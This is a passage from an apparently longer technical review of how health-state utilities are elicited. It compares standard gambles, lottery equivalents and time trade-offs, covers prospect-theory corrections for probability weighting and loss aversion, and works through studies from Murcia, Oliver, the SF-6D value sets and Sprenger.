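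Repeating each choice gives more direct evidence. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 students in Zurich choose 11 times between the gambles in each pair, and timed each choice. People take longer and make more mistakes when a choice is close, so how often and how quickly they pick an option can together show which one they prefer, without a specific model of the noise. The method identified a preference in about 90% of the choices. It showed a shift too large for noise to explain well. Depending on the prizes, 9% to 14% of the students preferred the risky option when the alternative was certain, but 52% to 65% did once both chances were scaled down.

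The effect is probably real, then, but its strength varies. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) had 2,102 people value gambles with 20 combinations of winning chance and common ratio. This time they did find the effect, which grew as the ratio became smaller and vanished at the two largest ratios.

In a lottery-equivalent question, the common ratio is q, so a stimulus lottery with q close to 1 may give nearly the same utilities as a standard gamble. A small q moves the question further from certainty but magnifies the effect of any error in p on the utility.

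### Taking probabilities at face value

The formula p/q treats a stated 35% chance as 35% and a stated 17% chance as 17%. Wakker and Deneffe point out that the lottery-equivalent method reduces but does not eliminate the effect of distorted probabilities, and that people still need to know the probabilities precisely. They add that two gambles are somewhat harder to compare than a gamble and a sure outcome.

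To see how much distortion can remain, take a woman for whom an illness has a true utility of 0.70. She weights probabilities as in the 1992 version of prospect theory and counts every outcome as a gain over death, so loss aversion plays no part. Her answers would be:

| Chance of the illness (q) | Equivalent chance of full health (p) | Utility by the formula (p/q) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% (standard gamble) | 89% | 0.89 |
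| 75% | 45.5% | 0.61 |
| 35% | 17% | 0.49 |

The standard gamble overstates her utility by 0.19, and the question with q = 0.35 understates it by 0.21. In her case, removing the sure outcome replaces one error with another of about the same size, and the estimate still depends on the probability the researcher chooses. *Equal Tails* proposes a modified lottery equivalent in which both gambles cover the same range of outcomes. In an experiment, its results agreed with those of the tradeoff method, which is designed to be unaffected by probability weighting.

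If Andreoni and Sprenger are right that the distortion occurs only near certainty, both lottery-equivalent questions would give the woman's illness a utility of about 0.70. Researchers can tell the two accounts apart by asking the same people about the same illness with different values of q, all well below 1.

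## What experiments with lottery equivalents found

In a 1998 experiment, 54 people rated three health states on a scale, then valued each one with a standard gamble and two lottery-equivalent questions, one with a stimulus probability of 0.5 and one with 0.75. Only 41 people gave usable answers. The utilities from the two lottery-equivalent questions did not differ significantly, as one would expect if the distortion occurs only near certainty. Under the 1992 version of prospect theory, an illness with a true utility of 0.70 would come out at 0.61 with the 0.75 lottery and 0.51 with the 0.5 lottery, but a gap of 0.10 could easily have gone undetected with so few people and such noisy answers.

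The standard gamble gave significantly lower utilities than the lottery equivalents. The researchers had predicted this because they thought certainty makes a good outcome seem better and a bad one seem worse, so a sure illness should look especially bad. Two later and more detailed comparisons, both from Spain, found the opposite, with the standard gamble giving higher utilities.

### Five methods, one group of students

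Bleichrodt and colleagues used five methods to measure the same utilities among 65 economics students at the University of Murcia. The students attended one session for each method, at least a week apart, and received €36. The figures below come from the 2005 working paper, which preceded a 2007 journal article.

The students valued two health states. In state A, a person has some problems with walking and with washing or dressing, moderate pain, and moderate anxiety or depression. State B is the same except that the person can't work, study or take part in family and leisure activities. Each state lasted 13, 24 or 38 years, followed by death. The table shows the questions for 24 years in state A. In every gamble, the outcome not shown was death.

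| Method | One option | The other option | Median answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability equivalence | 24 years in A for certain | A chance **p** of 24 healthy years | 68% |
| Certainty equivalence | **X** years in A for certain | The same chance p of 24 healthy years | 27 years |
| Value equivalence | 24 years in A for certain | The same chance p of **X** healthy years | 28 years |
| Lottery equivalent (probability) | A 35% chance of 24 years in A | A chance **r** of 24 healthy years | 17% |
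| Lottery equivalent (years) | A 35% chance of 24 years in A | A 35% chance of **X** healthy years | 11 years |

Value equivalence is a standard gamble in which the person states how good the better outcome must be. The researchers used each student's answer for p in the certainty and value questions, so under expected utility the student should have answered "24 years" to both. Instead, the students gave significantly longer times in the certainty questions for both states and all three durations, and usually in the value questions too.

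If every year of life counts equally, a 68% chance of 24 healthy years is worth 16.3 healthy years. If that is as good as 27 years in state A, the utility of A is 16.3/27 = 0.60. The lottery equivalent in years gives 11/24 = 0.46. The next table converts the median answers for each state and duration into utilities in the same way.

| State and duration | Value equivalence | Probability equivalence | Certainty equivalence | Lottery equivalent (probability) | Lottery equivalent (years) |
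| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, 13 years | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| A, 24 years | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| A, 38 years | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| B, 13 years | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| B, 24 years | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| B, 38 years | 0.59 × 43/38 = 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Utilities usually fall from left to right, from value equivalence (the highest) to the lottery equivalents (the lowest). For state A at 24 years, the probability form of the standard gamble gives 0.68 and the corresponding lottery equivalent gives 0.17/0.35 = 0.49. Using the lottery equivalent instead of the standard gamble therefore raises the apparent benefit of a cure by about 60%, from 0.32 to 0.51 of a QALY per year. At 13 years, however, certainty equivalence gives utilities about as low as the lottery equivalents do.

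The lottery equivalents also performed better in two other ways. Their two versions did not differ significantly from each other, and the answers hardly depended on how long the illness lasted. In the probability form of the standard gamble, by contrast, the median answer for state A rose from 58% at 13 years to 72% at 38 years. Under the QALY model, the utility of a state does not depend on how long it lasts, so the answer should be the same at every duration.

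However, the agreement between the two lottery equivalents depends on the assumption that all years count equally. If later years count for less, 11 healthy years are worth more than 11/24 of 24 healthy years, so the version in years gives a higher utility. The version in probabilities is unaffected because it has 24 years on both sides. When Bleichrodt and colleagues dropped the assumption and fitted a curve for the value of years under expected utility, the two versions differed significantly in every case. That curve may be too steep, because they chose it to bring all five methods as close together as possible, and the standard gambles among them are probably biased upward.

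Another limit of the experiment is that all the students used the methods in the same order, starting with probability equivalence, although Bleichrodt and colleagues saw no sign that this affected the answers. They also left out two students for state A and 19 for state B, because these students' choices implied that a longer life was not always better. The excluded students gave the lowest utilities, so the figures for B are probably too high for the group as a whole, but this does not affect the comparison between methods.

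### When prospect theory overshoots

Low utilities are not necessarily accurate ones. Bleichrodt and colleagues therefore reanalysed the answers with prospect theory, using the 1992 estimates for probability weighting and loss aversion. If death is the reference point in the lottery-equivalent question, both the illness and full health are gains. The utility is then a ratio of weights instead of a ratio of probabilities:

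u(A) = w⁺(0.17) / w⁺(0.35) = 0.241 / 0.345 = 0.70

The weighting function leaves 35% almost unchanged but raises 17% to 24%, which raises the utility from 0.49 to 0.70. The correction lowers the utilities from the other four methods or leaves them unchanged, which brings them close together and far below 0.70. With the same parameters, and with the standard gambles corrected for loss aversion where it applies, the median answers for state A at 24 years give 0.40 for probability equivalence, 0.46 for certainty equivalence and 0.47 for value equivalence. The lottery equivalent in years stays at 0.46 because both gambles have a 35% chance of success, so the weights cancel.

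Bleichrodt and colleagues concluded that their students overweighted small probabilities less than the 1992 estimates imply. Most answers to this question fell between 10% and 20%, where the 1992 curve predicts strong overweighting. When they fitted the curve to the students' own answers, γ was 0.79 for state A at 24 years, compared with the 1992 estimate of 0.61. With γ at 0.79, the lottery equivalent gives 0.59.

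They concluded that analysts who use standard gambles should interpret the answers with prospect theory, but those who use lottery equivalents may be able to keep expected utility and avoid estimating anyone's weights. They cautioned that this might not hold for other outcomes or probabilities.

A different reference point would also remove the overshoot in this example. If the students judged outcomes against 24 years in state A instead of death, the 1992 parameters would turn an answer of 17% into a utility of 0.42, close to the results of the other four methods. But Bleichrodt and colleagues report that other reference points did not reduce the differences between methods and fitted individual students' answers far worse. They had no independent evidence about which reference point people use when both options are gambles, and suggest that people might compare good outcomes with one reference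 point and bad outcomes with another.

None of the theories tested explained all the results. Of the ten possible pairs of methods for each state and duration, six to nine differed significantly under expected utility with all years counting equally, four to seven under prospect theory with the 1992 parameters, and one to four under prospect theory with parameters fitted to the students. The researchers also tried models in which people follow expected utility when both options are risky but treat sure outcomes differently. These models correctly predict that the lottery equivalents agree with each other and lie below the standard gambles, but they can't explain why the three standard gambles disagree with each other.

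### Chained lottery equivalents and people who won't trade

In *Testing the internal consistency of the lottery equivalents method using health outcomes*, Oliver (2005) tested whether the method passes the consistency check that the standard gamble often fails. He reasoned that loss aversion might arise when people weigh a sure outcome against a risk. If so, questions without a sure outcome should give the same utility whether or not the researcher chains them.

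Suppose state Q has a utility of 0.82 and a worse state R has a utility of 0.4. In a direct question, the stimulus lottery is a 50% chance of Q and a 50% chance of death. The person should find it as good as a 41% chance of full health and a 59% chance of death, since 0.41/0.50 = 0.82. In a chained question, R replaces death in both gambles, and the person should be indifferent at a 35% chance of full health, since (0.35 + 0.15 × 0.4)/0.50 = 0.82.

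Oliver found that the consistency of the lottery-equivalent method was "to some extent compromised", much like that of the standard gamble. In *Breaking the Floor of the SF-6D Utility Function*, Abellán Perpiñán, Sánchez Martínez and colleagues (2010) describe chaining as having a weaker effect on lottery equivalents. Even so, if the inconsistency persists when neither option is certain, a sure outcome can't be its only cause.

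Oliver later interviewed 25 fairly well-educated people about how they reason when they answer such questions. *A qualitative analysis of the lottery equivalents method* reports that the refusals to trade any chance of survival occurred with all three health states in the interviews, so they were not limited to one mild condition. Some people might be unwilling to trade survival for better health, whatever the condition. The refusals led Oliver to doubt the method's usefulness and to suspect that people form such preferences in response to how a question is framed.

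### Does the stimulus lottery matter?

Under expected utility, the probability a researcher chooses for the stimulus lottery should not affect the result. Rodríguez-Míguez, Pinto-Prades and Mosquera-Nogueira, in *Eliciting Health State Utilities Using Paired-Gamble Methods*, tested this with 455 members of the Spanish public, a much larger group than in the 1998 experiment. They randomly divided the participants into three groups that differed only in the probability in the stimulus lottery. Interviewers then asked participants to value nine health states.

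People gave higher utilities when the stimulus lottery offered a higher chance of full health. The differences were statistically significant but small, and people in all three groups were equally likely to consider a state worse than death. When Rodríguez-Míguez and colleagues reanalysed the answers with prospect theory, the differences between groups disappeared if the reference point was full health, but remained if it was death or the health state itself.

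This casts doubt on the recommendation to interpret lottery equivalents with expected utility. Bleichrodt and colleagues used only one stimulus probability, 35%, so their experiment could not have detected such an effect. The two studies also support different reference points, death in the students' answers and full health in the public's. An analyst who wants to correct a lottery equivalent therefore has no well-established reference point to use.

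### "Out of 100" and "out of 1,000"

Researchers also have to choose how to write a risk. Ten deaths out of 100 patients and 100 deaths out of 1,000 are the same risk, but people may pay more attention to the number of deaths than to the number of patients, which psychologists call ratio bias. In an earlier experiment where people won a prize for drawing a red jelly bean, 61% preferred a tray with 9 red beans out of 100 to one with 1 red bean out of 10, even though the tray of 10 gave a better chance of winning.

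Pinto-Prades, Martinez-Perez and Abellán-Perpiñán (2006), in *The influence of the ratio bias phenomenon on the elicitation of health states utilities*, looked for the same bias in health questions. They began with standard gambles. Two hundred economics students saw risks of death as rows of human figures, with half of the students seeing risks out of 100 and half seeing them out of 1,000. The two groups had given similar ratings to the health states beforehand, but their average utilities differed:

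| Health state | Risks out of 100 | Risks out of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some problems with walking, washing and dressing | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Some problems with usual activities, moderate pain and anxiety | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| All of these problems | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| All of these problems, and unable to wash or dress | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Students accepted a lower risk of death when risks were given out of 1,000 rather than out of 100. The resulting increase in utility is similar for all four states, but it removes a larger share of the benefit of curing the mild ones, because that benefit is smaller to begin with. Curing the worst state does 2.9 times as much good as curing the one in the top row when risks are out of 100, and 5.3 times as much when they are out of 1,000.

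Pinto-Prades and colleagues then tested a lottery equivalent on two groups of 180 members of the Spanish public. Respondents compared two treatments for a road injury. One carried a 1% risk of an injury that takes 18 months to heal, and otherwise left the patient with an injury that takes three or four months to heal. The other carried a higher risk of the 18-month injury, but otherwise returned the patient to normal health within days. Respondents stated the risk at which they considered the two treatments equally good.

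People who saw the risks out of 100 accepted an average risk of 37.1%, while those who saw them out of 1,000 accepted 17.6%. If the 18-month injury has a value of 0 and normal health a value of 1, the value of the milder injury is (1 − 0.371)/0.99 = 0.64 using the first average and (1 − 0.176)/0.99 = 0.83 using the second. The two groups gave almost identical answers to another question in which both saw risks out of 1,000, so different attitudes to injuries are unlikely to explain the difference.

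So removing the sure outcome does not prevent ratio bias. Prospect theory does not correct for it either, because it treats 10 out of 100 and 100 out of 1,000 as the same probability. Pinto-Prades and colleagues suggest using small denominators, such as 10, to find the rough range of a person's answer, and larger ones only to refine it.

The bias may not be general. Lefebvre, Vieider and Villeval (2009) ran two experiments with bets and found that the bias disappeared once they excluded effects of question order and gave people a real incentive to choose well. They also found no bias when they compared separate groups of people, the design that Pinto-Prades and colleagues had used. But experimenters cannot make choices about road injuries and death real, so the result for bets with real incentives may not apply to health questionnaires.

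### A questionnaire whose scores stopped at 0.3

Researchers in Spain have used a lottery-equivalent method to value health states on a large scale. The SF-36 is a general health questionnaire with 36 questions that is often used in clinical trials. Its answers don't give a utility, so the health economist John Brazier and colleagues used it to derive a simpler description of health, the SF-6D, which has six dimensions: physical functioning, limits on work and daily roles, social life, pain, mental health and vitality. Each dimension has four to six levels, which makes 18,000 possible states. To assign utilities to all of these states, researchers ask members of the public to value some of them and fit a statistical model to the answers.

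The British utilities for the SF-6D came from chained standard gambles. People first valued each state against the worst possible SF-6D state, then valued that worst state against death. In the 2004 version of the value set, the worst state has a utility of 0.296. The worst state on the EQ-5D, which the British valued with time trade-offs, scores −0.594. Because very ill patients can't score below about 0.3 on the SF-6D, it shows little benefit when their health improves somewhat, which researchers call a floor effect.

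Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues suspected that the standard gamble was partly to blame, and interviewed 1,020 people in the Murcia region with a lottery-equivalent method instead. Each person valued five of 78 health states. Their version of the question was new. The stimulus lottery was a 50% chance of full health and a 50% chance of the state being valued, h. The person compared it with a chance p of full health and otherwise death. Under expected utility, indifference means:

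p = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × u(h), so u(h) = 2p − 1

Someone indifferent at p = 80% gives the state a utility of 0.6. Someone who considers the state worse than death gives an answer below 50%. An answer of 30%, for instance, means a utility of −0.4. This solves the problem that an ordinary lottery equivalent has with such states. Because the 50% is fixed, no utility can fall below −1, though the lowest in the survey was −0.98.

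The researchers dropped 15 people for inconsistent answers and only seven for refusing to accept any risk of death for at least three of their five states. Refusals therefore caused far less trouble than in Oliver's interviews, though others in the survey may have refused once or twice.

In the resulting value set, the worst SF-6D state has a utility of −0.357. A treatment that restores someone in that state to full health therefore yields 1.36 QALYs a year, compared with 0.70 under the British values. When the researchers removed the 20% of people who gave the lowest valuations, the minimum was still −0.231.

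### How much of the drop comes from the method?

Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues asked a separate group of 60 people to value five of the states with a direct, unchained standard gamble. The average utilities were 0.07 to 0.18 higher than those from the lottery equivalents, and all five differences were statistically significant. But for two of the states, the lottery equivalent averages don't match those in the paper's longer list of valuations. For one of them, the longer list gives 0.826, which would put the lottery equivalent slightly above the standard gamble's 0.815. The comparison is more reliable for the other three states, where the differences were 0.07, 0.09 and 0.18.

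Probability weighting probably doesn't explain these gaps. Putting full health in the stimulus lottery moves people's answers much closer to 100%, where the 1992 curve predicts strong underweighting. For an illness with a true utility of 0.70, someone who weighted probabilities that way, and counted everything as a gain over death, would give answers implying a utility of 0.93 with this lottery equivalent and 0.89 with the standard gamble. Weighting alone would therefore have made the lottery equivalents higher, not lower. The certainty effect, or loss aversion in the standard gamble, fits the results better.

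But all five states were fairly mild, with standard-gamble averages of 0.78 or more, while the fall of 0.65 in the floor concerns the worst state, which nobody in the Spanish survey valued with a standard gamble. Some of the fall may come from the chaining in the British study, which tends to inflate utilities, and some from the way the British researchers rescaled answers below zero. Spanish and British people may also have different preferences. Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues accept that nationality plays a part but doubt that it can explain such a large difference, because the two countries' EQ-5D values are much more alike. They also acknowledge that lottery equivalents may give utilities that are too low.

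Martínez-Pérez, Abellán-Perpiñán and colleagues (2024), in *A Spanish value set for the SF-6D based on the SF-12 v1*, extended the method to the SF-12, a shorter questionnaire with 12 questions. They reused data from the same survey, keeping 998 of the 1,020 respondents and the 56 health states that the SF-12 can describe. The new values are again lower than the British ones, with a minimum of −0.071.

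The minimum is higher than −0.357 mostly because the SF-12 leaves out the most severe physical limitations. The longer version has six levels of physical functioning, and the worst, being limited a lot in bathing and dressing, lowers the utility by 0.338. The SF-12 version has only three levels, and the worst, being limited a lot in moderate activities, lowers it by 0.096. This difference of 0.242 accounts for most of the 0.286 gap between the two minimums. The new minimum is also an extrapolation, since nobody valued the worst state on the SF-12 version, and the lowest average among the 56 states was about 0.14.

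## How the reference point inside a question changes the utility

Hershey and Schoemaker suspected that people's reference point shifts when they have to state a probability. They proposed that people adjust one option while the other stays fixed, and take an outcome of the fixed option as their reference point. Bleichrodt and colleagues adopted this proposal.

In the probability form of the standard gamble, the fixed option is the sure outcome. Relative to that outcome, the gamble offers a possible gain (from the illness to full health) and a possible loss (from the illness to death). Suppose the illness has a utility of 0.70 and the person takes probabilities at face value. Without loss aversion, they would be indifferent at a 70% chance of full health, because the gain adds 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21 and the loss subtracts 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. If losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains, the loss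 subtracts 0.47, so the person would rather keep the illness. The chance of full health must rise to 84% for the gain and loss to balance, and the analyst records a utility of 0.84.

In certainty equivalence, the gamble stays fixed, so the reference point would be full health or death. A 2001 experiment by some of the same researchers suggested that it is death. Compared with death, no outcome in the question is a loss, so loss aversion has no effect and people seem less averse to risk. This would explain why probability equivalence gives higher utilities than certainty equivalence.

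### One answer, three utilities

Suppose a person is indifferent between having illness Q and taking a gamble that gives full health with probability p and death otherwise. Under prospect theory, the utility this implies for Q depends on the reference point.

If the reference point is the illness itself, the sure option is worth U(Q) and the gamble is a mixed one:

U(Q) = U(Q) + w⁺(p) × [1 − U(Q)] − λ × w⁻(1 − p) × U(Q)

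The U(Q) at the start of each side cancels, which leaves the weighted gain equal to the weighted loss:

w⁺(p) × [1 − U(Q)] = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × U(Q)

Solving for U(Q) gives:

U(Q) = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p)]

If the reference point is death, the illness is a certain gain of U(Q) and the gamble is a gain of 1 with weight w⁺(p), so U(Q) = w⁺(p).

If the reference point is full health, both options contain only losses. The illness is a certain loss of 1 − U(Q), and the gamble is a loss of 1 with weight w⁻(1 − p). Loss aversion multiplies both by λ, so λ cancels and U(Q) = 1 − w⁻(1 − p).

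In the experiment with the Murcia students, the median answer for 24 years in state A was 68%. With the 1992 parameters, w⁺(0.68) is 0.52 and w⁻(0.32) is 0.34. The last column of the table shows the reverse calculation for a person whose true utility is 0.70.

| Reference point | Formula for the utility | Utility if the answer is 68% | Answer if the true utility is 0.70 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
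| The illness (sure outcome) | w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + λw⁻(1 − p)] | 0.40 | 93% |
| Death | w⁺(p) | 0.52 | 89% |
| Full health | 1 − w⁻(1 − p) | 0.66 | 74% |

An analyst who assumes expected utility would read the answer of 68% as a utility of 0.68. That is almost correct if people's reference point is full health, but much too high if it is the illness. Most of the overestimate comes from loss aversion. Without it (λ = 1), the formula in the first row would give 0.60 instead of 0.40.

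The spread is wide enough to change a funding decision. Suppose a treatment costs £15,000 a year and restores patients to full health for as long as they take it. If the illness has a utility of 0.40, the treatment costs about £25,000 per QALY, at the bottom of NICE's range. At 0.52 it costs about £31,000, still within the range, and at 0.66 it costs about £44,000, well above it. All three figures come from the same answer to the same question, using the same theory and parameters.

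The Murcia experiment only partly supports the idea that the fixed option serves as the reference point. This idea correctly predicts that students would ask for more than 24 years in the certainty question. But in the value question, where students stated how many healthy years the gamble should offer, the sure outcome was fixed just as in the probability question. The reference point should have been the same, and students should have answered 24 years, but their median answer was 28.

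### Owning an outcome

Morrison reached a similar explanation from research on buying and selling. People usually ask for more money to give up an object than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. Sprenger cites a survey of 50 studies in which the median ratio of asking price to buying price was 2.6. The usual explanation is loss aversion, since a seller loses the object and a buyer loses the money.

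Morrison argues that a standard gamble puts people in the position of a seller. Probability equivalence gives them a sure outcome and asks which gamble they would swap it for, so they ask for a better gamble than they need. Certainty equivalence gives them a gamble and asks which sure outcome they would swap it for, so they ask for a better sure outcome than they need. Morrison therefore expects people to seem more risk-averse under probability equivalence than under certainty equivalence, whichever question comes first and whether the amounts are gains or losses. Hershey and Schoemaker's 1985 experiment found that pattern. They had considered an endowment effect but rejected it because, in their view, it fitted neither the size nor the pattern of the differences. Morrison disagrees with them about the pattern.

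Morrison also used the 1985 results to argue against a rival explanation, that people dislike gambling itself. Someone who dislikes gambling should avoid the gamble in both forms of the question. But participants who began with certainty questions were risk-seeking on average, meaning they asked for more than the gamble's average payout to give it up.

The endowment effect could also explain the high utilities from chained gambles, because the person starts from a sure outcome at every link. Suppose an illness Q has a true utility of 0.70, a worse state R has a true utility of 0.40, and a person weighs losses 2.25 times as much as gains but doesn't distort probabilities. A direct question about Q gives 0.84, as above, and a direct question about R gives 0.60. When R replaces death in the gamble for Q, the possible gain and the possible loss are both 0.30, so the person is indifferent at a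 69% chance of full health. The chained utility of Q is then 0.69 + 0.31 × 0.60 = 0.88, which is further above the true 0.70 than the direct answer of 0.84.

By the same reasoning, the utility should rise when the researcher replaces the success outcome instead. If R is the sure outcome and Q replaces full health as the success outcome, the chained utility for R is 0.63, compared with 0.60 from the direct question. Oliver found no significant rise, though with 30 people he could easily have missed a rise of 0.03.

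All of this evidence is indirect, because nobody in these studies said what they were comparing the outcomes with. Morrison shows only that people answered as they would if they felt they owned the fixed option.

### Listening to people answer

Van Osch and Stiggelbout asked 45 healthy Dutch people to think aloud while they answered standard gambles about six states of rheumatoid arthritis. The wording was deliberately neutral, with no mention of an operation or of which situation the person was in.

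The researchers then searched the transcripts for remarks in which a person used one outcome as a starting point and described another as a gain or a loss. One person, for instance, spoke of either continuing to live with the complaints or having an operation that might succeed or fail. The researchers counted this as starting from the arthritis. They counted "I will stay healthy, or lose it all, or end up with rheumatism" as starting from good health. Of the remarks they classified, 52% started from the arthritis, 45.5% from good health and 2.5% from death.

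People also talked about goals, such as raising children or staying independent, and 77% of those remarks were about the arthritis. In these, people usually said the arthritis would make the goal impossible.

Van Osch and Stiggelbout concluded that the sure outcome is most often the reference point and that analysts should correct standard gambles with the formula for mixed gambles. Their figures support the first conclusion, but only narrowly. The second is harder to accept because in nearly half the remarks the reference point was good health. For a person with that reference point, an answer of 68% means a utility of 0.66, but the formula for mixed gambles would give 0.40.

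The percentages are also based on the number of remarks rather than the number of people, so talkative respondents count for more. Some respondents found it hard to talk while deciding, and a person may use a reference point without mentioning it. About half of the sample were university students.

Good health probably came up so often because the respondents already had it. If so, patients with arthritis might answer differently. Van Osch and Stiggelbout suggest researchers could reduce the uncertainty by telling everyone to imagine they are already in the health state and are considering a treatment. They cite earlier work in which such an instruction affected the reference point, and they believe researchers give one unintentionally in many studies. The instruction would make studies easier to compare, but it would also bring loss aversion into the answers of people who would otherwise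 have started from good health.

### Attention to the number being adjusted

The transcripts are also relevant to a different bias, called scale compatibility. People tend to give more weight to a feature of the options when they answer in the same units. They pay more attention to length of life when the answer is a number of years, and to probabilities when it is a probability.

An analyst can't tell from this whether standard gamble utilities will be too high or too low. Bleichrodt (2002), in *A new explanation for the difference*, a paper on why standard gambles and time trade-offs disagree, points out that a standard gamble contains three probabilities. A person who concentrates on the 100% chance of the sure outcome finds it more attractive and asks for a better gamble, which raises the utility. Concentrating on the chance of death also raises the utility, because the gamble looks worse.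 Concentrating on the chance of full health lowers it, because the gamble looks better and the person accepts a lower chance of full health.

Van Osch and Stiggelbout therefore counted how often people mentioned each probability. People hardly ever mentioned the 100%, and for all six states they mentioned the chance of death more often than the chance of good health. Those who focused more on death also gave higher utilities (correlation 0.40). The researchers took this as evidence that scale compatibility makes standard gamble utilities too high.

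But the correlation doesn't show that attention changed anyone's answer. A person who dreads death will talk about it more and demand better odds. Loss aversion could also produce the correlation if the arthritis is the reference point, because death is then the only loss in the question.

Reversing a question is one way to separate loss aversion from scale compatibility, and it is easiest with the time trade-off. In the usual version, a person states how many healthy years are as good as, say, ten years with an illness. If the answer is seven, the utility is 0.7. Loss aversion raises this figure because the person starts from ten years and dislikes giving any up. Scale compatibility also raises it, because answering in years leads the person to give extra weight to length of life. In the reversed version, the person states how many years with the illness are as good as seven healthy ones.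 The person now gives up health, so loss aversion lowers the utility, but scale compatibility still raises it because the answer is in years.

Bleichrodt used these biases to explain why standard gambles usually give higher utilities than time trade-offs. The traditional explanation is that later years count for less than earlier ones. Seven healthy years are then worth more than 70% of ten healthy years, so the time trade-off gives too low a figure. He considered this correct but incomplete:

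| Source of error | Standard gamble | Time trade-off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Later years count for less | No effect | Too low |
| Probability weighting | Usually too high | No effect |
| Loss aversion | Too high | Too high |
| Scale compatibility | Uncertain | Too high |

The known errors in the standard gamble mostly push utilities in the same direction, while some of those in the time trade-off may cancel out. This could be why several studies found that time trade-off utilities agreed better with people's own preferences. Bleichrodt warns that correcting a time trade-off only for the value of later years could make it less accurate, because nothing would then offset the upward errors. He calls this conclusion tentative and adds that the biases may differ between people.

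Scale compatibility may also explain the 28 years in the Murcia experiment. The students had to answer in healthy years, so they probably gave more weight to length of life. The sure option guaranteed 24 years of life and the gamble did not, so they asked for a longer life in the gamble.

### A gamble as the reference point

In the accounts so far, people compare everything with a single outcome. In 2006, Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed that the reference point can itself be a gamble. People then compare each outcome they might get with each outcome they expected they might get. Sprenger tested this idea in an experiment published in 2015, using the difference between probability equivalence and certainty equivalence.

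Suppose losses weigh twice as much as gains and every dollar has the same value. If the reference point is a sure $10, a gamble between $30 and $0 is a chance to gain $20 or lose $10. If p is the chance of winning $30, the person is indifferent when p × 20 = 2 × (1 − p) × 10, so p is 50%. A person without loss aversion would be indifferent at about 33%.

Now suppose the reference point is a gamble with a one-third chance of $30 and otherwise nothing. If the person takes a sure $10 instead, it is a loss of $20 if they expected $30, which has a one-third chance, and a gain of $10 if they expected nothing, which has a two-thirds chance. The average loss and the average gain are both $6.67. If the person keeps the gamble, they may win $30 after expecting nothing, or win nothing after expecting $30. Each has a probability of 2/9, so the average gain and the average loss are again $6.67. Because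 gains and losses are the same for both options, loss aversion doesn't favour either, and the person is indifferent at the fair price of $10.

The theory therefore predicts that a sure $10 matches a 50% chance of $30 in the probability form and a 33% chance in the certainty form. Among the 76 students who answered both forms, the averages were 54% and 31%.

The result counts against models of disappointment, in which people compare a gamble's outcomes with the sure amount that the gamble is worth to them. That amount doesn't depend on which option is fixed, so both forms should give the same result. It also counts against the strictest version of Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, in which people correctly foresee what they will choose and use that as their reference point. Sprenger had to assume instead that students used the fixed option as their reference point, because they saw it first and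 compared everything else with it. His experiment therefore tests the theory and this assumption together, and can't confirm either one separately.

His instructions avoided mentioning owning, trading or exchanging. For about half of the students, he stapled miniature banknotes representing the fixed option to the answer sheet to strengthen their attachment to it. This had virtually no effect on their risk attitudes, so the fixed option's special role doesn't seem to depend on a feeling of physical possession.

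Later experiments gave less support to the idea that expectations set the reference point. In *Randomizing Endowments*, Lorenz Goette and his co-authors, including Sprenger, told participants that they might be forced to exchange what they owned. If the idea were right, people who would probably lose an object anyway should have been more willing to sell it. But among 930 participants, sellers valued the object more highly than buyers did at every probability of a forced exchange.

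These accounts agree that probability equivalence gives too high a utility, but they disagree about certainty equivalence. If Morrison is right, certainty equivalence gives too low a utility, and the correct utility lies between the two. If people follow Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, certainty equivalence gives the correct utility. If people take death as their reference point and weight probabilities as in the 1992 version of prospect theory, it usually still gives too high a utility, because most health questions involve probabilities that people underweight. A researcher who averages the two forms when they disagree is therefore favoring one of these accounts.

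### Is loss aversion really the cause?

If loss aversion explains the gap between the two forms, the most loss-averse people should show the largest gap. Sprenger found some support for this. Students who seemed more loss-averse in questions with a sure amount were also more risk-averse in questions with a gamble on both sides (correlation 0.48). But students stated a probability in both sets of questions, so a general dislike of risk could have produced the correlation.

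Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, measured loss aversion separately. They asked 4,000 American adults, with real money at stake, what they would pay for lotteries and what they would accept to give them up. People asked more to sell than they would pay to buy, but the researchers found little evidence that this gap was related to loss aversion. Buying and selling prices were weakly correlated at best. Trading lotteries isn't the same task as a standard gamble about health, but Morrison's explanation rests on the similarity between them. The explanation for this well-established gap is therefore still uncertain.

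People also vary a great deal. *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes* cites a review of eight experiments in which an average of 22% of participants gave gains more weight than losses. For someone with λ at 0.5 who starts from the illness, an answer of 68% would mean a utility of 0.75. Correcting that answer with λ at 2.25 would move the estimate below 0.68, further from the true value.

### When both options are gambles

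The fixed-option rule identifies a single reference point in probability equivalence because the sure option has only one outcome. In a lottery-equivalent question, the fixed option is itself a gamble. If the stimulus lottery offers a 35% chance of the illness and otherwise death, the reference point under the rule could be the illness, death, or perhaps the whole lottery.

With the 1992 parameters, the utility calculated from the Murcia answers is 0.70 if the reference point is death, 0.68 if it is full health, and 0.42 if it is the illness. Loss aversion can therefore affect answers to a question without any sure outcome, provided that people's reference point lies between death and full health.

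If the whole lottery is the reference point, the usual formulas no longer apply. Bleichrodt and colleagues note that it is unclear how to model probability weighting in that case, and that the extension of the theory they knew of assumes people don't weight probabilities. Sprenger's questions with two gambles gave mixed results. When the fixed gamble was between $30 and $10 and the varied one between $30 and $0, Kőszegi and Rabin's theory predicted the answers well. When he swapped the two gambles, the theory predicted no risk aversion, which was wrong at middling probabilities. But students seem to have found the second version confusing, since all 11 in that group who switched back and forth within a list did so in these questions.

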